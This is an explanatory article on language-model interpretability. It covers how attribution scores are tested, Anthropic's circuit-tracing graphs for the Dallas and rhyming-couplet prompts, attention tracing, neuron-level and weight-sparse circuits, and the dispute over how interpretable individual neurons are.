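In another test, the groups that SPEX found matched sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the people had marked only which pieces of text were relevant, not how they combine. Their marks can confirm that SPEX found the right pieces, but not that it described the interactions correctly. Both research teams also admit that long lists of interactions are hard to read.

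### Testing the scores

Researchers usually test these scores by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. In a deletion test, they remove the tokens with the highest scores, and the probability of the original answer should fall sharply. In a retention test, they keep only those tokens, and the probability should stay high.

The two tests can give contradictory results. Suppose a method ranks "Answer in one sentence" above "Be brief", as Shapley values do. Deleting the top instruction barely changes the chance of a short answer, so the score appears wrong, but keeping only that instruction gives a chance of 0.94, so the score appears right.

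In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three tasks. They replaced the embeddings of the chosen tokens with zeros and repeated this for many numbers of tokens. The table gives the retention result minus the deletion result, so higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
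| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients did no better than random scores on two of the three tasks. Average attention beat both gradient methods here, although *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* reports that people often consider gradient methods more faithful than attention. Several methods worked well when the answer came from one place in a passage but were much weaker on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

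The last row shows Jantsch and colleagues' own method, which traces the answer token's score backwards through the layers. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also introduces a method and reports that the method came first on all five measures in its comparison. Researchers choose the tasks, settings and competing methods for such comparisons, so a win for their own method is weaker evidence than a win for someone else's.

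Plain gradients look far better in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studied 60 failures on tests of mathematics, programming, following instructions and acting as an agent. Perturbing tokens according to the gradient scores fixed 96.7% of the failures. Two methods that pass the output's score back through the layers fixed all 60. The paper compares the token the model chose with a named alternative, and a small change may reverse the choice if it was close. The tests that Jantsch and colleagues used require ranking many tokens well, which is probably harder.

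Huang and Chan found a flaw in a popular softer version of these tests, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the prompt, so it does better on the retention test. On film reviews with a Llama model, the test kept about 80 words on average with random scores and about 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores got 0.132 on the retention test, and integrated gradients got 0.089.

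Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, then compared eight existing methods and one of their own on five datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Random scores now came last on retention for both models, as they should. But no method clearly won, and most beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. On deletion, averaged over the datasets, random scores still beat attention on one model and plain gradients on the other.

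All these tests evaluate a score by how well it predicts the effects of ablation, so they share its weaknesses. An embedding of zeros is not a normal input, and a model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles the complete prompt.

Asking people whether a heat map looks right doesn't solve the problem either. In Dong and colleagues' user study, participants found the explanations reasonable and accurate in more than 80% of cases. That is useful to know about a product, but people can only judge whether the highlighted words would have mattered to them. If the model relied on a token that no reader would have picked, a faithful heat map would look wrong.

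### What a developer can use today

Developers can use existing software for this. Google's tutorial *Prompt debugging with LIT* describes the Learning Interpretability Tool, a free program that highlights the influential parts of a prompt. A developer can edit the prompt in the program, run the model again and see how the highlights change. The program runs on a local machine or in the cloud, and the tutorial uses Gemma, Google's family of open models. Google also recommends the program for policy and legal staff, who may find the highlights easier to use than code but are less likely to know that a blank word can matter.

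Developers who rent a commercial model usually can't get its gradients or attention weights, but they can mask words and compare the answers, as Dong and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate, small model on many prompts and answers from the commercial one, then use it to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the answer. This avoids rerunning the commercial model with parts of the prompt masked. They describe these scores as observational, not causal. A sentence could score highly because it often appears alongside such answers, even if removing it wouldn't change the answer.

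Scores can be useful without being complete explanations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their scores to remove the less important passages from prompts that contained several documents, most of them irrelevant to the question. The models then answered more accurately, and the scoring took much less computation than one extra run of the model.

For debugging, a heat map is most useful as a shortlist of words to test. If it highlights 20 words in a 5,000-word system prompt, the developer can delete those words one at a time and then in pairs to see which ones make a difference. Doing this for the whole prompt would take far too many runs. However, the developer will miss a pair like "never" and "fails" if the heat map highlighted neither word.

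## Can researchers trace the path from a word to the answer?

Ablations and attribution scores link the words of a prompt to the answer but don't show the steps in between. To find those steps, researchers have to work with the numbers inside the model. Anthropic's researchers described a way to do this in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and a second paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, starting with the Dallas prompt.

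### Replacing neurons with features

Because a typical neuron has many unrelated functions, the researchers trained a second set of components, called features, to do the neurons' work. Like a neuron, a feature reads the list of numbers at one position and adds a pattern to it. But training pushes each feature to stay at zero most of the time, and many features become active only in texts with something recognisable in common, such as a mention of Texas.

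If x is the list at some position and w is the feature's own set of weights, its activation there is

a = w · x if this is above a threshold, otherwise 0

A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

loss = Σ (neurons' output − features' output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but a less accurate copy of the neurons. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. By the researchers' measure of error, it missed about 22% of the neurons' output.

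The original model with features in place of neurons is called the replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. (These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence.)

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They run the original model, measure the difference between the features' output and the neurons' output at every layer and position, and add each difference to the replacement as an "error node". They also copy the attention weights from the original run and treat them as fixed numbers. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features reach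 the answer in the same way as the neurons. Error nodes have no interpretation and no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there.

With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, errors and earlier features:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.6, it adds 3 to the "Texas" feature's input. The attribution graph shows each of these contributions as an arrow, and the arrows lead to one token of the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes the weakest ones. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

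The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each feature by reading text in which it is active, then group related features by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough for all their cases.

Labelling is error-prone. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for two-digit addition by running all 10,000 possible sums and plotting when each feature was active, and they found many mistakes. For example, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A label such as "Texas" can't be checked this thoroughly, because nobody can list every test case for it. The features in a group also vary in when they are active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku continues with "during", and no feature was active on all 12.

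### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains these main paths, after grouping:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to name a capital.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, and both also raise the score of "Austin" directly.
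- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The word "Dallas" affects the answer by at least two routes. One is a two-step inference, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The other goes directly from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut the model may have learned because the two cities often appear in the same texts. An attribution score for "Dallas" would combine both routes into one number. Lindsey and colleagues also noticed a feature late in the model that makes "Austin" less likely when it is the probable next word. They suspect, but are not certain, that such features regulate the model's confidence.

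All of this describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, the researchers suppressed groups of features inside Haiku by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that were not capitals.

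The most convincing test changed the middle step. The researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence that the state is a step on the way to the capital than replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, which also leads to "Sacramento" but changes every later step at once. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the inserted features did not represent a US state.

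These tests have some weaknesses. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so suppressing it below zero puts the model into a state that it would probably never reach by itself. Part of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers, which aren't guaranteed to match the graph. They chose their labels and groups before they saw the results. But according to Ameisen and colleagues, the team usually tried the change over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect.

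More systematic tests gave mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off single features, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the strengths in the graph. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences compounded over further layers. They concluded that their accounts may be accurate only at a very coarse level, which is the level of "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin."

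### A rhyme that starts at a line break

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise by waiting until the end of the line to pick a word that both rhymed and made sense.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. Features active on "it" activated features for words with a similar ending, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both candidates were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also influenced the words between the line break and "rabbit". The graph for "like" contained the same "rabbit" features. When the researchers suppressed them, the model chose wording that suited "habit".

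To check the location, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, one position at a time. The probability of the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In a poem that opened with "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

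Much of the influence of "grab it" on "rabbit" passed through the line break, though someone looking for the cause of "rabbit" in the prompt would pick only "carrot" and "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues saw the same thing elsewhere. For instance, features for harmful requests often became active on the line break after the user's message. This might be one reason changes to spacing and punctuation can alter an answer, though the rhyme experiments didn't test that.

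The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the 30 million features may not have included the right words. Work on other models suggests that planning at the line break is far from universal:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) could change the rhyme by altering activations at the line break in Gemma2 9B, a Google model, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size.
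- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained small programs to predict the rhyme word from a model's activations. In the Gemma-3 family, their advantage at the line break over the next position grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. This shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced couplets in models such as Qwen-3 14B and found that they started the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that recognise the approaching line end caused attention to go back to the end of the first line.

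An explanation of how one model found its rhyme may therefore be wrong for another model that wrote the same couplet.

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own rough judgment, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. The published cases are all successes, and even in those the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph covers a single token of the answer. An experienced reader can spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but the tests take extra time.

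Tracing sometimes fails because of the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in a jumble of capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. The researchers could see features related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to any part of the request. The features probably copied the neurons poorly because such text is unusual.

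A word can also work by switching features off, but the graphs normally show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To see this effect, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and look at the features that were active in at least one of the two. They therefore faced the problem of choosing an alternative word again.

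Longer prompts are harder to trace because they have more active features. At 235 per token, the ten-token Dallas prompt has about 2,350, and a 5,000-token system prompt would have over a million.

Nobody seems to have published a newer success rate of this kind. Later papers mostly report how much of the influence in a graph avoids error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which introduces a new way to train the features, reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. Roughly, the replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's words, and the completeness score also gives credit for paths that are only partly accounted for. A graph could score well on both even if a reader couldn't understand it.

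More people can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for several popular open models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people explore the graphs. Researchers at EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, among others, have worked on replicating and extending the method. But it requires access to a model's weights, so a developer who pays to use Claude or GPT can't apply it to the model behind their product.

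### Why attention goes to a word

Fixing the attention weights leaves a large gap in the explanation. A graph can show what the value at each position contributed, but not why each position received its share of attention. If one word affects the answer only by directing attention to another, the graph will have no path from the first word to the answer.

This seems to have happened when Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, but "National" had almost no influence. The researchers suspect it mainly affected where attention went. In the Dallas prompt, a word such as "containing" may affect the answer partly in the same way.

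In other cases the gap removes the whole explanation. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why attention went to that word rather than to "visiting", which also came earlier. When asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this to the letter B next to the correct year, but doesn't show how the model picked that option.

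Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover such cases. The score for how well a query matches a key depends on the lists of numbers at two positions. If these lists are sums of features f and g with activations a and b, the score is also a sum:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + terms for errors and constants

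W combines the head's query and key tables. Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one at each position, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most to the head's attention. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs for a single head.

For Aunt Sally, the important heads combined a tendency to attend to any name with a tendency to attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already copied information from the first "Aunt" onto "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed this information from the calculation in the relevant heads, the model suggested common names for aunts instead. For the war question, they found "correct answer" features on the option with 1945. When they moved these features to another option, the model chose that option instead. Because of error nodes, they could not find out exactly how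 the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study why Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. They found that some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In the prompt with "yellow", replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "no". The earlier graphs could not have explained why the two words lead to different answers, because they kept attention fixed.

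The extension has drawbacks. Softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so a complete explanation should also cover why attention did not go elsewhere, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. Kamath and colleagues also used a different kind of feature, for which contributions through the neurons no longer add up exactly, so their explanations may be more specific to the prompt being studied.

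### Tracing the model's own neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the replacement model is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the combined output of a layer's neurons. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the circuit, the part of the model that produces a particular behaviour, about 100 times smaller. A better way of calculating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

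They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". They measured m, the difference between the scores of the two verbs, and set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

Switching off about 200 neurons was enough to remove nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

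Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas case on the chat version of the same model. Their program picked out 257 neurons, and another program had already written descriptions of them. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups that matched those in Haiku, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". But one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds mainly to words that end in "un". Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand also makes it easier to find the groups one expects. Still, changing a group's activation changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed "Texas", the model answered with the capitals of other states.

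The researchers also tried 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This extends the original Dallas case by identifying a component that has the same role across many prompts.

Neurons are part of the model itself, so this approach has no error nodes and requires no extra training. It still treats the attention weights as fixed. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Researchers also dispute whether a neuron has a single meaning. The follow-up by Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* (2026), uses Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise what each group of neurons does. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the grouping of features in the kind of graph Anthropic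 uses. These tools reduce manual work, but a person still has to check the labels they produce.

### Models with most connections removed

OpenAI researchers instead trained models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set more and more of the weights to zero during training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

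One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues could give every step:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron as its key, so attention from the last position goes to the opening mark.
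3. The head uses the output of the other neuron as its value and copies the type of mark to the last position, where it determines the closing mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, including the parts that directed attention to the opening mark. The circuit still did the task almost perfectly when everything else in the model was set to average values, and removing the circuit's parts severely damaged the model's performance. The circuit is close to a program slice, but a slice is valid for every input, and Gao and colleagues claim this mechanism only for the examples in their task.

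The researchers could also predict a mistake. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far. In a long list, this average should become too small, and the model should wrongly use only one closing bracket. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Knowing the circuit's steps let the researchers predict what the model would do on new prompts, just as knowing the order program lets a programmer predict the postage.

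Gao and colleagues spent about a day of work on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. It is still hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and commercial models have billions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

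To apply the idea to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. Researchers could then change something they understand in the sparse model and see how the change affects the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is again a replacement that may work differently from the original.

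## Would understanding every neuron explain the effect of a word?

Anthropic's researchers find a model's neurons too hard to read, so they replace them with features and then have to deal with the replacement's errors. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers gave up on neurons too early. If he is right, engineers may one day have an accurate description of every neuron in a model. They would still have to find out which neurons a particular word affected and what those neurons did to the answer.

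### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, in which one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes what was long the usual view, that cats and cars had nothing relevant in common as far as anyone could tell. On this view, the neuron just happened to respond to two unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A high activation in this one could mean a cat or a car.

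The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons and five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, the pair means "dog". If A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, it means "apple".

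Suppose the five patterns point in directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When only "dog" is present, a test for its neighbour "apple" gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, which is small enough for the model to ignore. But if the concept on the other side of "apple" is also present, the test gives 0.62, and the model may wrongly detect an apple. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

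A neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. Two neurons could store just two concepts, each as a mixture of both neurons, and both neurons would be polysemantic even though each concept could have had its own neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition does imply polysemanticity, because if a model has more concepts than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one.

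### Sparse autoencoders

To find the patterns, researchers trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that converts a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training balances the accuracy of x̂ against the number of active features. It strikes the same kind of balance for the features in Anthropic's attribution graphs, but those features predict the neurons' output from the neurons' input.

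Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers tried this on a tiny one-layer model and rated how well a person could explain its neurons and features, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. The raters judged features in separate ranges of activation, and the median score was 12.

By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, the findings had become much less clear. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also become active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. For practical work such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. On the AxBench benchmark, even simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering a model's output.

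Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers, whose weights are random. Common summary scores often couldn't show whether the features an autoencoder found came from the model's training. One possible reason is that text already contains overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning. But an engineer who finds a readable "Texas" feature can't assume the model learned to use it and has to intervene on the feature to find out.

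### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata, who helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks he misread it and that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These images are a reasonable test of the new description because they have nothing to do with cats or cars.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, each neuron in the smaller versions should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, he says, their neurons responded to broader concepts, such as cars in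 general rather than particular kinds of car.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found, however, that in AlexNet, another early image model, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows twigs. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to "pr" but also to long strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they were "pr" words.

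His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model computes two totals from the list of numbers at its position and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (v · x)

Here g and v are sets of weights, and SiLU is a function that turns strongly negative totals into nearly zero. The g part acts as a gate because the neuron adds almost nothing when that part is near zero. When the gate is open, the activation can be positive or negative, and a negative activation adds the neuron's pattern in reverse. Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

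In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and sorted these roles into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues describe some as "genuinely polysemantic".

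An average rise of 2.9% in the loss is small. A loss of 2 would rise by 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. But the probabilities of a few tokens could change much more than that, just as "please" can affect individual questions in ways a benchmark score doesn't show. An engineer who wants to explain one answer can't safely ignore the weak activations until she has checked that removing them leaves that answer's probability about the same.

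### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Press reports often set the new figures beside one from 2023, when Cammarata worked on a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. The researchers behind these shares counted different things:

| Model | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose short description accounted for over half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
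| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

In the 2023 test, a neuron passed only if GPT-4's description of it predicted how active it would be. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) passed. A neuron can fail this test and still have one main meaning if its strong activations share a clear theme but its weaker ones don't fit the description. Both figures are for the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different definition. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

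Counting poles also makes it easier to reach 90%, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two successes, even though it has no single function.

An older paper, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, gave estimates higher than 1.7% for the share of neurons people could understand. Human evaluators had a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models, and for about 60% when the researchers replaced the neurons' usual function with one meant to make them more readable.

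Mowshowitz calls Cammarata's work a solid contribution but says the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata warns against relying on the number because it changes with how far into the weak activations a researcher looks and what they count as one thing. He says he kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a rough figure.

### What the critics dispute

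Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the definition matters. Its training history may explain why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself". But someone who knows only that the neuron was active can't tell which of them was in the prompt, and someone who had only the label "iy" would not have predicted the response to "do it yourself". For explaining a word's effect, a neuron with two related triggers can be as ambiguous as one with two unrelated triggers. The modes that Tigges and colleagues identify partly resolve this ambiguity, since they separate a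 neuron's roles by the other neurons involved.

Nanda's concern about neurons in combination would apply even if every neuron were labeled correctly. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and no one could describe them all in advance.

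Partial understanding may still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other models. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, so size alone may not be an obstacle. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the methods work on the labs' closed models, whose architectures are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. A company could audit its own model, but a developer who rents the model would have to trust the company's result.

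*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the same family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study is self-published and has not yet tested the 90% claim, which is about what neurons mean rather than how many are needed. It suggests that an engineer would have more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each one were clearer.

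### From a list of neurons to the effect of a word

Suppose an engineer had a perfect description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model. If she ran the Dallas prompt and looked up the active neurons, she would have nearly three million descriptions to read, 286,000 for each of the ten tokens. Many of these neurons would be just as active without "Dallas", because they respond to other words or to the text being in English.

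Arora and colleagues found their 257 neurons for the same prompt by calculating which ones affected the answer. A dictionary describing every neuron would have made their circuit easier to read, but would not have shown which neurons were in it.

To find the neurons that "Dallas" affected, the engineer needs a second run with a named alternative, such as "Oakland". If neuron i has an activation of aᵢ in the first run and aᵢ′ in the second, its direct effect on the score of "Austin" is roughly

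(aᵢ − aᵢ′) × (wᵢ · u)

where wᵢ is the pattern that the neuron adds and u is the row for "Austin" in the final table. With activations of 6 and 1 and a product wᵢ · u of 0.3, the neuron contributes 1.5 to the difference in score. Neurons with the same activation in both runs contribute nothing, so she can leave them out of this comparison.

The formula leaves out indirect effects. A neuron in an early layer may not affect the score of "Austin" directly but may activate later neurons that do, so the engineer also needs the connections between neurons. Their effects don't simply add up, because of the gates. For example, a "say Austin" neuron might have a gate total of 4 when the prompt asks for a capital and 0 otherwise, while its other total is 3 when the state is Texas and 0 otherwise. Its activation is about 12 when both conditions hold and zero if either is missing. Even with an accurate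 label for this neuron, the engineer would not know how much of the 12 to credit to "Dallas", since the word has no effect on this neuron unless "capital" is also there.

She also has to explain how attention brought information from "Dallas" to the neurons at "is", because she can't tell from a neuron's description which earlier word supplied its input in this prompt.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) tried to supply this link for GPT-2 Small. Some attention heads spread their attention widely and respond only weakly to which words are present. For these heads, the sum that softmax divides by stays close to its average, so the researchers could estimate it once from a sample text and treat it as fixed. The combined influence of several such heads on a neuron then becomes a simple sum over the surrounding words. The researchers applied this approximation to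 neurons in the first layer of a small, old model. It suits only these steady heads, not heads that pick out one particular word, as in the Aunt Sally example.

Finally, the engineer has to test her account by changing neurons during a run, and changing one at a time may not be enough. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neurons that promote the same answer can duplicate each other's effects, like the two instructions to be brief. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so good descriptions could help her choose which ones to switch off together.

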